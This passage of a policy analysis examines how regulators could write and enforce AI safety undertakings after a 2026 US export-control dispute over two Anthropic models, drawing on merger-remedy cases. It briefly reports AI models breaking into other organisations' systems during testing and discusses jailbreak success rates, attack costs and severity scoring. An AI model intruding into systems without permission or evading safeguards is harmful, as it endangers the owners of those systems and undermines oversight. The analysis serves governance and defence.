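Frontier models meet few of those conditions. They are neither simple nor standardised, and companies replace them every few months. The published parts of Anthropic's June 2026 agreement mention government testing but no independent monitor. If Kwoka is right about the conditions, AI safety promises should be harder to enforce than most merger promises.

The conflict of interest may be milder for AI developers than for merged companies, though. A merged company can profit directly from the harm it has promised to avoid, such as overcharging a rival, whereas Anthropic gains nothing when someone uses its model to attack a hospital. The commercial pressure to loosen safeguards is real but less direct. Merger studies can't show how much difference this makes, because nearly all the promises they examine concern competition.

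These studies also don't provide a failure rate that can be applied to AI. Kwoka's 13% is a change in prices, not the share of promises that companies broke, and the European ratings measure whether competition survived. The results of safety promises are even harder to measure, because the harms they are meant to prevent may be very rare. If the chance of a disaster involving a particular model were 1% each year, and a promise cut that to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without a disaster would rise from about 90% to about 95%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the promise had worked.

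Authorities will therefore have to judge safety promises largely by what companies do, much as the FTC judged its firewalls, and they should collect evidence on whether the safeguards are getting better or worse. Kwoka has suggested that American authorities require companies filing for a merger to agree to supply post-merger data, so that researchers can later find out what happened. An AI authority could similarly require a company to supply results from a set of safeguard tests before approval and to keep supplying results from the same tests afterwards. Without the earlier results, researchers will have no baseline for telling whether the safeguards changed.

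## Deciding whether to accept promises in exchange for access

A government that controls market access can refuse a product, approve it unconditionally, or approve it in exchange for promises. A promise is worth asking for only if the product is too dangerous without it and safe enough with it, and if the company will probably keep its promise. The government should approve a product unconditionally if it is already safe enough, and refuse it if no promise would make it so.

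In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, doubts that there is a right answer to how strict controls should be. If officials control too little, hostile governments get technology with military uses. If they control too much, American companies lose the revenue that pays for their next products, and foreign buyers look for other suppliers.

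Merger authorities have a legal test, which is whether the deal would harm competition. American officials had no similar test for frontier models in June 2026. According to *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, including the administration. By then the Commerce Department had been negotiating with Anthropic for nearly two weeks.

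### Did Commerce have the power to refuse?

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited two provisions as its legal basis. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations under the Act lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

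The letter went beyond those countries and covered every foreign national. "Is informed" letters usually concern specific customers, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the customer sends a question and gets an answer. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce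 lacked that power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out a possible reply for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. But that would justify controlling only some answers. To defend a blanket ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

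The strength of the government's case on foreigners inside the US depends on what those foreigners can see. Some of Anthropic's foreign employees work directly with model weights, and giving them that access is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein points out that barring them might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The case is much weaker for a foreign customer in Boston who only types questions. Commerce could argue that such a customer might copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a deemed export, it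 is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn a chat with Fable 5 into one.

Other departments might have raised these doubts if Commerce had consulted them. S&P Global reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve "is informed" letters. So Commerce can impose a licence requirement alone, but all four departments review a company's application for the licence. A wider review wouldn't necessarily have helped Anthropic, though, because the Pentagon was already fighting the company in court.

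That other dispute gives some idea of how useful a lawsuit would have been. In February and March 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that these actions were unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

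Anthropic won, but it took about six months, while the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted eighteen days. A company with no sales of its newest product may sensibly make promises to a government even if it could beat that government in court. In American merger review, by contrast, the companies can refuse to offer anything if the FTC's case is weak and wait for it to sue.

The weak legal basis could still matter later. If Anthropic broke a promise and Commerce tried to restore the controls, the company's lawyers could argue that Commerce never had the power to impose them, and this time Anthropic might have less reason to settle quickly.

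### Four forms a promise can take

If officials decide to bargain, they also have to choose a legal form for the promise. The table compares the letter that Lutnick used on 30 June with three alternatives.

| Form | Who acts on a breach | What they can do | Who can check the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter reserving reimposition | Commerce | Require a licence again | A court, if the company sues |
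| Licence with conditions | Commerce | Revoke or narrow the licence; seek penalties for unlicensed exports | A court, if the company sues or contests a penalty |
| Consent decree | The government, through a judge | Ask the judge to punish contempt | The judge who decides whether there was a breach |
| Binding commitments under the EU's AI Act | European Commission | Reopen the case, fine the company, restrict or withdraw the model | EU Court of Justice |

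Lutnick's letter is the quickest of these to write and act on, but as far as its published terms show, breaking a promise is not an offence in itself. The penalties in his 12 June letter, as described in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), were for giving foreigners access without a licence. Anthropic no longer needs a licence, so Commerce would have to restore the requirement before it could punish anyone for violating it.

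Commerce can also reinstate the restriction without proving a breach. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that Lutnick based the withdrawal partly on an updated evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. A later evaluation could find a higher risk.

Commerce could instead have kept the licence requirement and granted Anthropic a licence with conditions. Serving a customer outside those conditions would be an unlicensed export, so officials could seek a penalty for that one breach and leave the product on sale. The partial clearance of Mythos 5 on 26 June worked similarly, because Anthropic still needed a licence to serve any organisation not on the approved list. Licence conditions suit a product with a few hundred known customers better than one anybody can sign up for. They also depend on the same disputed theory that access is an export.

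Under a consent decree, an official who suspects a breach has to convince a judge. That protects the company from political shifts in Washington and lets the judge fit the penalty to the breach. But a consent decree settles a lawsuit, so the government has to sue first. Given the doubts about its legal power, suing would have been a real risk for Commerce, and a court might not have acted within days.

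### Binding commitments in Europe

The EU's AI Act allows this kind of bargain. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale or withdraw it. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk and the company offers commitments to reduce it, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

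EU competition law already has a similar procedure for companies under investigation, and the two sides bargain for similar reasons. The company avoids a longer case, and the Commission gets changes without having to prove everything it suspects.

Even if a commitment is binding, it isn't clear that the company can be fined for breaking it. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". But a commitment is offered by the company, not requested by the Commission, and Article 101 doesn't list breaking one as a separate ground.

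A company could therefore argue that it can't be fined just for breaking a commitment. The Commission would have a good answer, because it can also fine a company for infringing the Act's main rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the company doesn't respect its commitments, if it supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

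That last ground resembles Lutnick's "should circumstances change", but it is narrower because the change must concern the model's risks. The EU's Court of Justice can also review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to *Recital 169*, part of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The regulation lets the Commission use interim measures to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The Commission must first find that the company appears to have broken the Act, whereas Commerce did not have to find that Anthropic had broken any rule when it acted on 12 June.

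The Commission has had little time to use these powers. It could enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), and it sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

In October, the European Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So neither company had yet made binding commitments over these incidents.

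The Commission's case may not be strong. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the companies think the lawyers are right, they have less reason to offer much. Europe's legal basis is clearer than Commerce's was in June, but it doesn't settle every case.

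### When does keeping a promise pay?

Whatever form a promise takes, the company may be tempted to break it if that saves more money than it risks. A simple test compares the two amounts. Let *C* be what the company saves by breaking the promise, such as revenue from customers whom a strict safeguard would drive away. Let *L* be what it loses if the government acts, *p* the chance that the government finds out about a breach, and *q* the chance that it acts once it has found out. The company gains from keeping its word when

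*p* × *q* × *L* ≥ *C*

The left side is the loss the company should expect, on average, if it breaks the promise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown would cost a company $900 million and that loosening a safeguard would save it $40 million. If *p* and *q* are both 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.2 × $900 million, or $36 million. That is less than the $40 million saving, so the breach pays, even though the possible loss is more than 20 times the saving. If better monitoring raises *p* to 0.5, the expected loss rises to $90 million and the breach no longer pays. With *q* at 0.2, the company breaks even when its chance of getting caught is about 22%.

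An authority can raise *p* by monitoring more closely, but *q* is harder to control and tends to fall as more customers depend on the model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the government acted on 12 June, yet one customer, Legion, sued eleven days later over its lost access (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). After a year on the market, a model may be running in hospitals, banks and government offices, which would all suffer in a shutdown and complain to Congress. Security teams that use it to find bugs would lose it too. Officials would hesitate to shut it down, and the company would know that. The June action is therefore weak evidence that the government would shut down an established model.

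If *p* is 0.5 and *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.08, the expected loss drops back to $36 million and the breach is profitable again. Dependence also raises *L*, because a company with more customers has more revenue to lose. But if *L* doubles while *q* falls by more than half, the threat still weakens.

A smaller penalty can therefore deter more than a bigger one if officials are more likely to use it. With *p* at 0.5, a $300 million fine that they had an 80% chance of imposing would create an expected loss of $120 million. A $900 million shutdown that they had only a 20% chance of ordering would create an expected loss of $90 million. Italy's Garante had this problem of a large penalty it was unlikely to use when it threatened to block ChatGPT again.

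The test also shows what is wrong with a government that might punish a company whether or not it keeps its word. Let *r* be the chance that the controls return for some unrelated reason, such as a political quarrel. If they were coming back anyway, the breach would cost the company nothing extra, so in the simplest version the test becomes

(1 − *r*) × *p* × *q* × *L* ≥ *C*

With *p* at 0.5, *q* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.6, the expected loss from a breach falls from $90 million to $36 million. A 60% chance of arbitrary punishment is an extreme assumption, but any fear of it weakens the reason to comply. Lutnick has broad freedom to reimpose controls, but that threat works best if Anthropic believes he will use it only after a breach.

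The formula leaves out several reasons a company may keep a promise. Its staff may believe in the promise, a scandal might scare off customers, or the company may be cautious enough to avoid even a small risk of a very large loss. The formula also counts only the company's own costs. If a loosened safeguard let someone attack a hospital, most of the damage would fall on other people and might never show up in the company's accounts. An authority deciding whether to accept a promise should therefore consider how bad a breach would be, as well as how likely the company is to keep the promise.

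### The argument over case-by-case deals

The case for bargaining quickly comes mostly from officials. Kessler pointed to the June executive order as the framework for now and expected more rules on releases, but he told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". On this view, a model with serious hacking abilities could do harm within days, while a new law might take years. Officials who don't yet know what rules they need can learn from negotiating. Anthropic's customers also got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks.

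Some outsiders accept part of this. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thought the controls might reflect a legitimate security concern but might equally be misguided or disproportionate. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study that favours government approval of AI models, Mark and Scher (2025) warned that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for the technology. But they concluded that Congress would have to pass a law first, because American courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it takes on a question of great economic or political importance.

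Many critics want that law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic's models. It proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and define a process.

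Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had asked for something similar two days before Lutnick's letter arrived. He called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI research done by AI. Amodei also thought the government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks, but he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

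Officials would still have to make hard judgments under a statute. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if government testers and a developer still disagree when the 30 days allowed by the executive order run out. It also notes that the government has cut a third of the staff of its main civilian cybersecurity agency, one of three agencies responsible for setting up the tests. Even a good appeal process would not help much if nobody in government had the expertise to judge the model.

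Published criteria may also soon be out of date. Mayer Brown suggests a middle way under existing law, in which Commerce identifies the technical features that concern it and publishes a control that applies to every developer. Commerce's control list already has a holding category it could use. Companies would then know in advance what triggers a licence requirement, though Commerce would still need to show that the export laws cover AI models.

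Merger review suggests that officials can bargain within a legal framework. They negotiate each merger remedy for a single deal, but they do so under a statute, and the European Commission and the CMA publish guidance on what they will accept. The strongest criticism of the June bargain is that it had no such framework, not that officials negotiated with a single company. The lack of a framework was easier to excuse in the first few weeks than it is six months later.

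### Unrelated demands

Other critics worry about what officials will ask for once companies need their permission. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written a month before the crackdown, uses China as a warning. China began requiring companies to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public chatbots in 2023. According to Loesel, regulators then started withholding approval until satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values". He fears that an American government might first ask for safeguards against hacking and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

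China already censored the internet heavily, so its example doesn't show that every approval system ends this way. The United States provides better evidence. The August ruling found that the US government had punished Anthropic unlawfully after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. The government's 15% share of Nvidia's Chinese sales was also unrelated to safety.

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other's. Nothing in the published terms of the Anthropic deal looks like a political favour.

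Large companies may mind this sort of system less than expected. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that firms with good access to the White House can gain more from shaping officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law, while smaller rivals struggle to get that access. If so, the companies best placed to challenge a bad condition may be the least likely to do so, as with Nvidia and AMD.

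Loesel would keep pre-release testing voluntary and leave it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This would stop the government from demanding unrelated concessions, but it also couldn't require a developer to address the testers' concerns before releasing a model.

### Losing customers to Chinese models

The remaining worry is that foreign customers will stop relying on American AI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and said it showed why Europe needed its own AI. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, argued that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Reinsch says strict American controls have encouraged foreign alternatives before, including for night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption.

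An eighteen-day interruption probably didn't make many customers switch suppliers by itself. The larger harm is that a foreign bank choosing a supplier now has to consider whether Washington might cut off its access without warning. Chatham House, in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), called the American approach volatile and thought it undermined global safety efforts. Lifting the controls did not remove that problem, because Lutnick can still restore them.

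Competition from China is a stronger argument against long or sudden bans than against conditions in general. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but they think the US could regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as they say China and European states do. A foreign customer might well prefer an American model with known conditions to an unrestricted one that could suddenly become unavailable.

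## Writing undertakings that can be checked

A promise that officials accept from a company is easiest for outsiders to check if it states what the company must do, how this will be measured, by what date, for which products, for how long, and who in the company is responsible. If one of these is missing, the two sides will probably argue about it. For example, the cable company Comcast and the financial news company Bloomberg spent more than two years arguing over where one television channel belonged in a list.

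### Comcast and the news channels

In January 2011, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and cable television, let Comcast take control of NBCUniversal. The deal gave Comcast the business news channel CNBC and therefore a reason to make competing channels harder to find. Bloomberg, which ran one of those channels, had pressed for a condition to prevent this.

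The FCC set a condition on how Comcast grouped news channels. If Comcast "now or in the future" placed a "significant number or percentage" of them "substantially adjacent to one another", in what the FCC called a neighbourhood, it had to include every independent news channel in that neighbourhood.

In Washington, Comcast carried CNN, Headline News, CNBC, MSNBC and Fox News on channels 35 to 39 and Bloomberg on channel 103, according to Next TV's *Bloomberg Threatens FCC Complaint Over Comcast Neighborhooding Condition*. Bloomberg asked Comcast to move its channel, but Comcast refused, saying Bloomberg had misread the condition. Bloomberg complained to the FCC in June 2011.

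The FCC's *Bloomberg L.P. v. Comcast Cable Communications, LLC* (2012) describes how both sides cited dictionary definitions of "significant". Bloomberg said four news channels in any five consecutive positions were "significant" because the word can mean a noticeably large amount. Comcast preferred the definitions "having meaning" and "important", and its expert said that a typical neighbourhood had ten or more news channels. Comcast also argued that "now" covered only a new standard line-up that it was introducing when the merger closed, not its existing line-ups.

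In May 2012, FCC staff agreed with Comcast about the dictionary but still adopted Bloomberg's test of four channels in five positions. They also ruled that "now" included existing line-ups. Comcast had 60 days to move Bloomberg at 106 headends, the local facilities that send out a cable company's channels, according to Next TV's *FCC Orders Comcast to Put Bloomberg TV in 'News Neighborhoods'*.

Both companies appealed, and a new dispute began over high-definition channels, which the condition did not mention. Comcast wanted to comply in some places by putting a high-definition version of Bloomberg in a high-definition news group and leaving the standard version where it was. FCC staff rejected this in August 2012 but suspended their order at some headends until the commissioners could rule.

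In *Bloomberg L.P. v. Comcast Cable Communications, LLC* (September 2013), the FCC's commissioners largely upheld the staff's decisions. They treated the standard and high-definition versions of Bloomberg's channel as separate channels, each entitled to a place in a news group. But where a line-up had several news groups, Comcast had to put Bloomberg in only one and could choose which. Bloomberg had mainly wanted to be near CNBC. It had once proposed wording that would have covered "all such neighborhoods", but the FCC had not adopted it, and the commissioners counted that against Bloomberg.

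The Philadelphia Inquirer, quoted in Roush's *FCC rules in favor of Bloomberg Television* (2013), called the decision a win for Bloomberg. It came 32 months after the merger's approval, and the condition was to last only seven years, according to Next TV's *Bloomberg Wants FCC Action on Comcast Neighborhooding Compliant*. Comcast had agreed in mid-2012 to move the channel in some places, but at other headends more than a third of the condition's term passed before the decision.

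By the end, the FCC had in effect rewritten the condition in terms that officials could probably have used in 2011. Wherever four news channels occupied any five consecutive positions in a local line-up, old or new, Comcast had to place each independent news channel in one such group, counting standard and high definition separately.

Exact wording has a drawback, because a company can see what it can do without breaching the undertaking. A cable company facing the four-in-five test could avoid it by keeping three news channels together and moving the fourth. The commissioners worried that too heavy a duty would lead Comcast to break up its news groups altogether.

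Still, exact wording makes disputes easier to settle. The FCC had defined an independent news channel partly by what it showed between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m. Eastern time. When the two companies disagreed about whether Current TV was a news channel, officials looked at its programme schedule.

### Promises about effort, process and results

A company can promise to try, to follow a procedure or to achieve an outcome.

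| Duty | Example | What is easy to check | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Work diligently on safety standards | Whether meetings took place | Attend meetings and change nothing |
| Process | Give officials a new model 30 days before release | Dates and documents | Hand over the model and ignore the findings |
| Result | Keep the success rate of certain attacks below 1% | The rate, if both sides accept the test | Train the safeguards on the test; block harmless requests too |

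The Anthropic bargain relies heavily on promises of effort. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters wrote that under Lutnick's letter of 30 June the company had agreed to "work diligently" with the government on protocols for its models. It would be very hard to prove that Anthropic had not done so.

AI companies use similar language in rules they write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big steps such as pausing development. They also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. This may be pragmatic, as the study acknowledges, since a company can't specify the fix for an attack that hasn't been invented yet. But it can specify when it will start work, whom it will tell and what it will do if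 no fix is ready.

Promises about results come closest to what the public cares about, but officials can easily ask for too much, as the White House did when it first demanded that nobody be able to jailbreak Fable 5. A company that accepts an impossible duty is in breach from the first day, and the government can then choose when to punish it.

### What a 99% block rate leaves out

In over 99% of cases, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers found. An undertaking that relied on that number alone would set a weak standard.

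Suppose 1% of attempts get through, and each attempt has the same chance whatever happened to the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 attempts this is 1 − 0.37, or about 63%. An attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts, which a simple program could make quickly. To hold someone with 100 attempts to a 5% chance of success, the safeguards would have to block about 99.95% of attempts. At that rate, someone with 1,000 attempts would still have a 40% chance.

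Jailbreak success rates for current models are in this range. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51% for the OpenAI model and 95% for Google's.

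Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who keeps repeating a failed prompt may fail every time, and the company may close the account. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. This is a reason to pair a block rate with a duty to suspend accounts after a set number of blocked requests.

A more serious problem is that a block rate measured on one known technique doesn't show how well the company blocks others. A company that blocks technique A 99.5% of the time meets a 99% standard for A, but attackers can still use technique B, which the company has never tested and which works 40% of the time. Testers therefore need to include attacks that the company hasn't seen.

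A company can also raise its block rate by refusing almost everything, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. The FCC and Comcast had not agreed in advance on what counted as "significant".

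Over-blocking is less of a worry in an undertaking than in a benchmark, because paying customers complain about it. But a company on a tight deadline may well choose a fix that also blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's June classifier, built in about two weeks, flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

Another measure is how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Cost is a more relevant measure because an attacker can buy more attempts. But the estimate depends on the testers' skill and falls as new techniques spread, so an undertaking would have to name the testers and their budget.

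### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A block rate also counts every success equally, whether the model has explained a well-known bug or written working ransomware. In June, Anthropic said it would draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that Anthropic modelled the idea on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for rating software flaws.

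In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer first assesses what the jailbreak adds to existing tools. If it adds nothing, the score is 0. Otherwise, the scorer adds points for the other three criteria: breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. The total sets a minimum level, which the scorer may raise if, for example, nobody can fix the jailbreak soon.

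The one-way rule would be useful in an undertaking because a company couldn't argue a bad score down afterwards. But Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether to raise a score.

The first step matters most. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the flaws in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could write the report's one demonstration of an attack, so the jailbreak would probably have scored 0. If the government had followed the scale in June, the finding that led it to restrict two models would have required no action. Anthropic and many outside experts would say that is the right result. An official worried about the safeguards would say that the scale rates only the damage one jailbreak can do, not what that jailbreak suggests about what else might get past them.

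A score also needs a deadline. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and gives the example of a jailbreak already being used to devastate power grids or banks. But Anthropic itself decides when the severity is confirmed, and it gives no deadlines for less severe classes.

Other scales would rank the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 in which a quarter of the points depend on how many developers' models a technique works on. A jailbreak that affected only one of five developers would lose two points, however dangerous that developer's model was.

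*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft. The idea has spread beyond one company in five months, but it is still a proposal, and it comes from the industry whose products it would grade.

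### Rewriting the three undertakings

Officials could use terms like these below to make the three undertakings in Lutnick's letter easier to check. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department has proposed them, and the deadlines are only examples. "Covered model" means Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later Anthropic model that does at least as well as Fable 5 on a hacking test named in an annex.

Anthropic's first undertaking was to proactively detect and address security risks. A checkable version might read:

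> A security risk is (a) a technique that makes a publicly available covered model perform a task on Anthropic's July 2026 lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, or (b) an unintended internet connection in a test of a covered model. Anthropic will score each technique within 24 hours of learning of it. It will block a technique that scores 4 within a further 24 hours, a 3 within seven days and a 2 within 30 days, or switch off the affected capability until it can do so. It will cut an unintended connection within one hour of discovering it.

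Anthropic's lists already include building malware, writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic says it may change the lists, so the term uses a dated version. The definition leaves out jailbreaks of Mythos 5 because approved partners use that model for some of the listed tasks. Part (b) covers the kind of mistake that let Claude models break into real systems during tests this summer.

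The option to switch off a capability means Anthropic can always comply, even if it has no fix. There also needs to be a test of whether the technique has been blocked. Government testers could make 300 attempts, including their own variations on the technique, and require all of them to fail. If 1% of attempts could still succeed, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing would be good evidence that the success rate was below 1% for attacks of that kind. But a safeguard that let through only 0.1% of attempts would still fail the test about a quarter of the time, so the two sides should agree in advance on a larger second test.

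Anthropic would have some reason to score a jailbreak 2 instead of 3, because the lower score would give it 23 more days. Officials could score the jailbreak too and apply the higher of the two scores. They would also need to know the date from which the days are counted. Anthropic lets anyone report a Fable 5 cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, so an outside researcher can often prove that date.

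The second undertaking was to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases. This one works best as a process:

> At least 30 days before giving anyone outside the company a new covered model, Anthropic will give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to the model and its safeguards, and assign two technical staff to answer questions. CAISI will send its findings by day 21. Before release, Anthropic will reply to each finding in writing, stating what it has changed or why it has changed nothing.

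The hacking test replaces Anthropic's vaguer standard of models that "materially advance the capability frontier". CAISI's deadline protects Anthropic from officials who delay a release by staying silent. Anthropic could still reject every finding and release the model, but its written reply would create a record of what it knew beforehand. Preventing such a release would require a government veto, which is close to the mandatory licensing that the June executive order disclaimed.

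The third undertaking was to inform the government of malicious activity:

> Anthropic will telephone CAISI's duty officer within 24 hours of confirming that a covered model has broken into a computer without its owner's permission, helped someone do so, or helped someone build malicious software. It will report a suspected case within 72 hours of an employee first reviewing it. Both duties apply whether a customer, an employee or the model itself began the activity.

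The 72-hour limit stops Anthropic from delaying a report by never confirming a case. EU data protection law gives companies the same time to tell regulators about most leaks of personal data. The clock starts when a person looks at the case, because starting it at every automated alert would force Anthropic to send CAISI many false alarms. The company could still avoid the deadline by leaving alerts unread. The last sentence of the term would settle whether Anthropic had to report the break-ins during testing, which the published wording leaves unclear.

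All three terms could run for two years from 30 June 2026. A named Anthropic executive could sign a statement every three months listing any deadlines the company had missed, so Anthropic couldn't later claim that nobody senior knew about them.

Anthropic might welcome more exact terms than Comcast would have wanted. Comcast could leave many of its channel line-ups unchanged while the FCC worked out what "significant" meant. Vague wording gives Anthropic no such advantage and leaves the government more leeway than the company, because Commerce decides for itself whether Anthropic has kept its commitments and can restore the controls without a hearing.

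## Monitoring whether the promises are kept

Exact wording only helps if somebody checks what the company does. An authority can learn about compliance from its own staff, the company, a monitoring trustee, an outside auditor, or people who complain, but any of these can miss a breach.

| Source | Who pays | What it can see | How it has failed or could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own reports | Company | Everything, but the company decides what to pass on | Microsoft's reports missed a fault affecting 15 million people |
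| Monitoring trustee | Usually the company | Whatever the terms let it inspect | In one European merger, the trustee never contacted the partner that ran the infrastructure |
| Government staff | Taxpayers | Whatever the law or the agreement allows | Too few people and too few visits |
| Outside auditor | Usually the company | Records relevant to the questions in its instructions | Facebook's assessors approved its privacy controls while it was breaking its privacy order |
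| Rivals and customers | Themselves | Their own dealings with the company | They may not notice, or may fear reprisals |
| Employees | Nobody, though they risk their careers | Internal records and conversations | They may stay silent to keep their jobs |

### Microsoft's missing browser screen

In 2004, the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position in PC operating systems and told it to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. Judging whether that information was complete took expertise, so the Commission used a monitoring trustee. It chose Neil Barrett, a computer scientist, from several candidates Microsoft had proposed, according to Legalbrief's *EU names trustee for Microsoft* (2005).

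Microsoft later complained that the trustee had "inappropriate contacts" with its competitors, according to Out-Law News' *European Commission defends role of Microsoft Trustee*. But the trustee almost had to talk to them, because they were the ones trying to use the information. The Commission then fined Microsoft €280.5 million, and later €899 million, for failing to comply. The trustee had no power to force compliance, but his reports helped the Commission show that Microsoft was violating its obligations.

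In 2007, the EU's Court of First Instance ruled that the Commission could not force Microsoft to pay for a trustee with independent access to its premises, staff and source code. That ruling concerned an order imposed on an unwilling company. An authority negotiating with a company can ask it to accept a trustee as a condition of approval, but it has to ask before it gives that approval.

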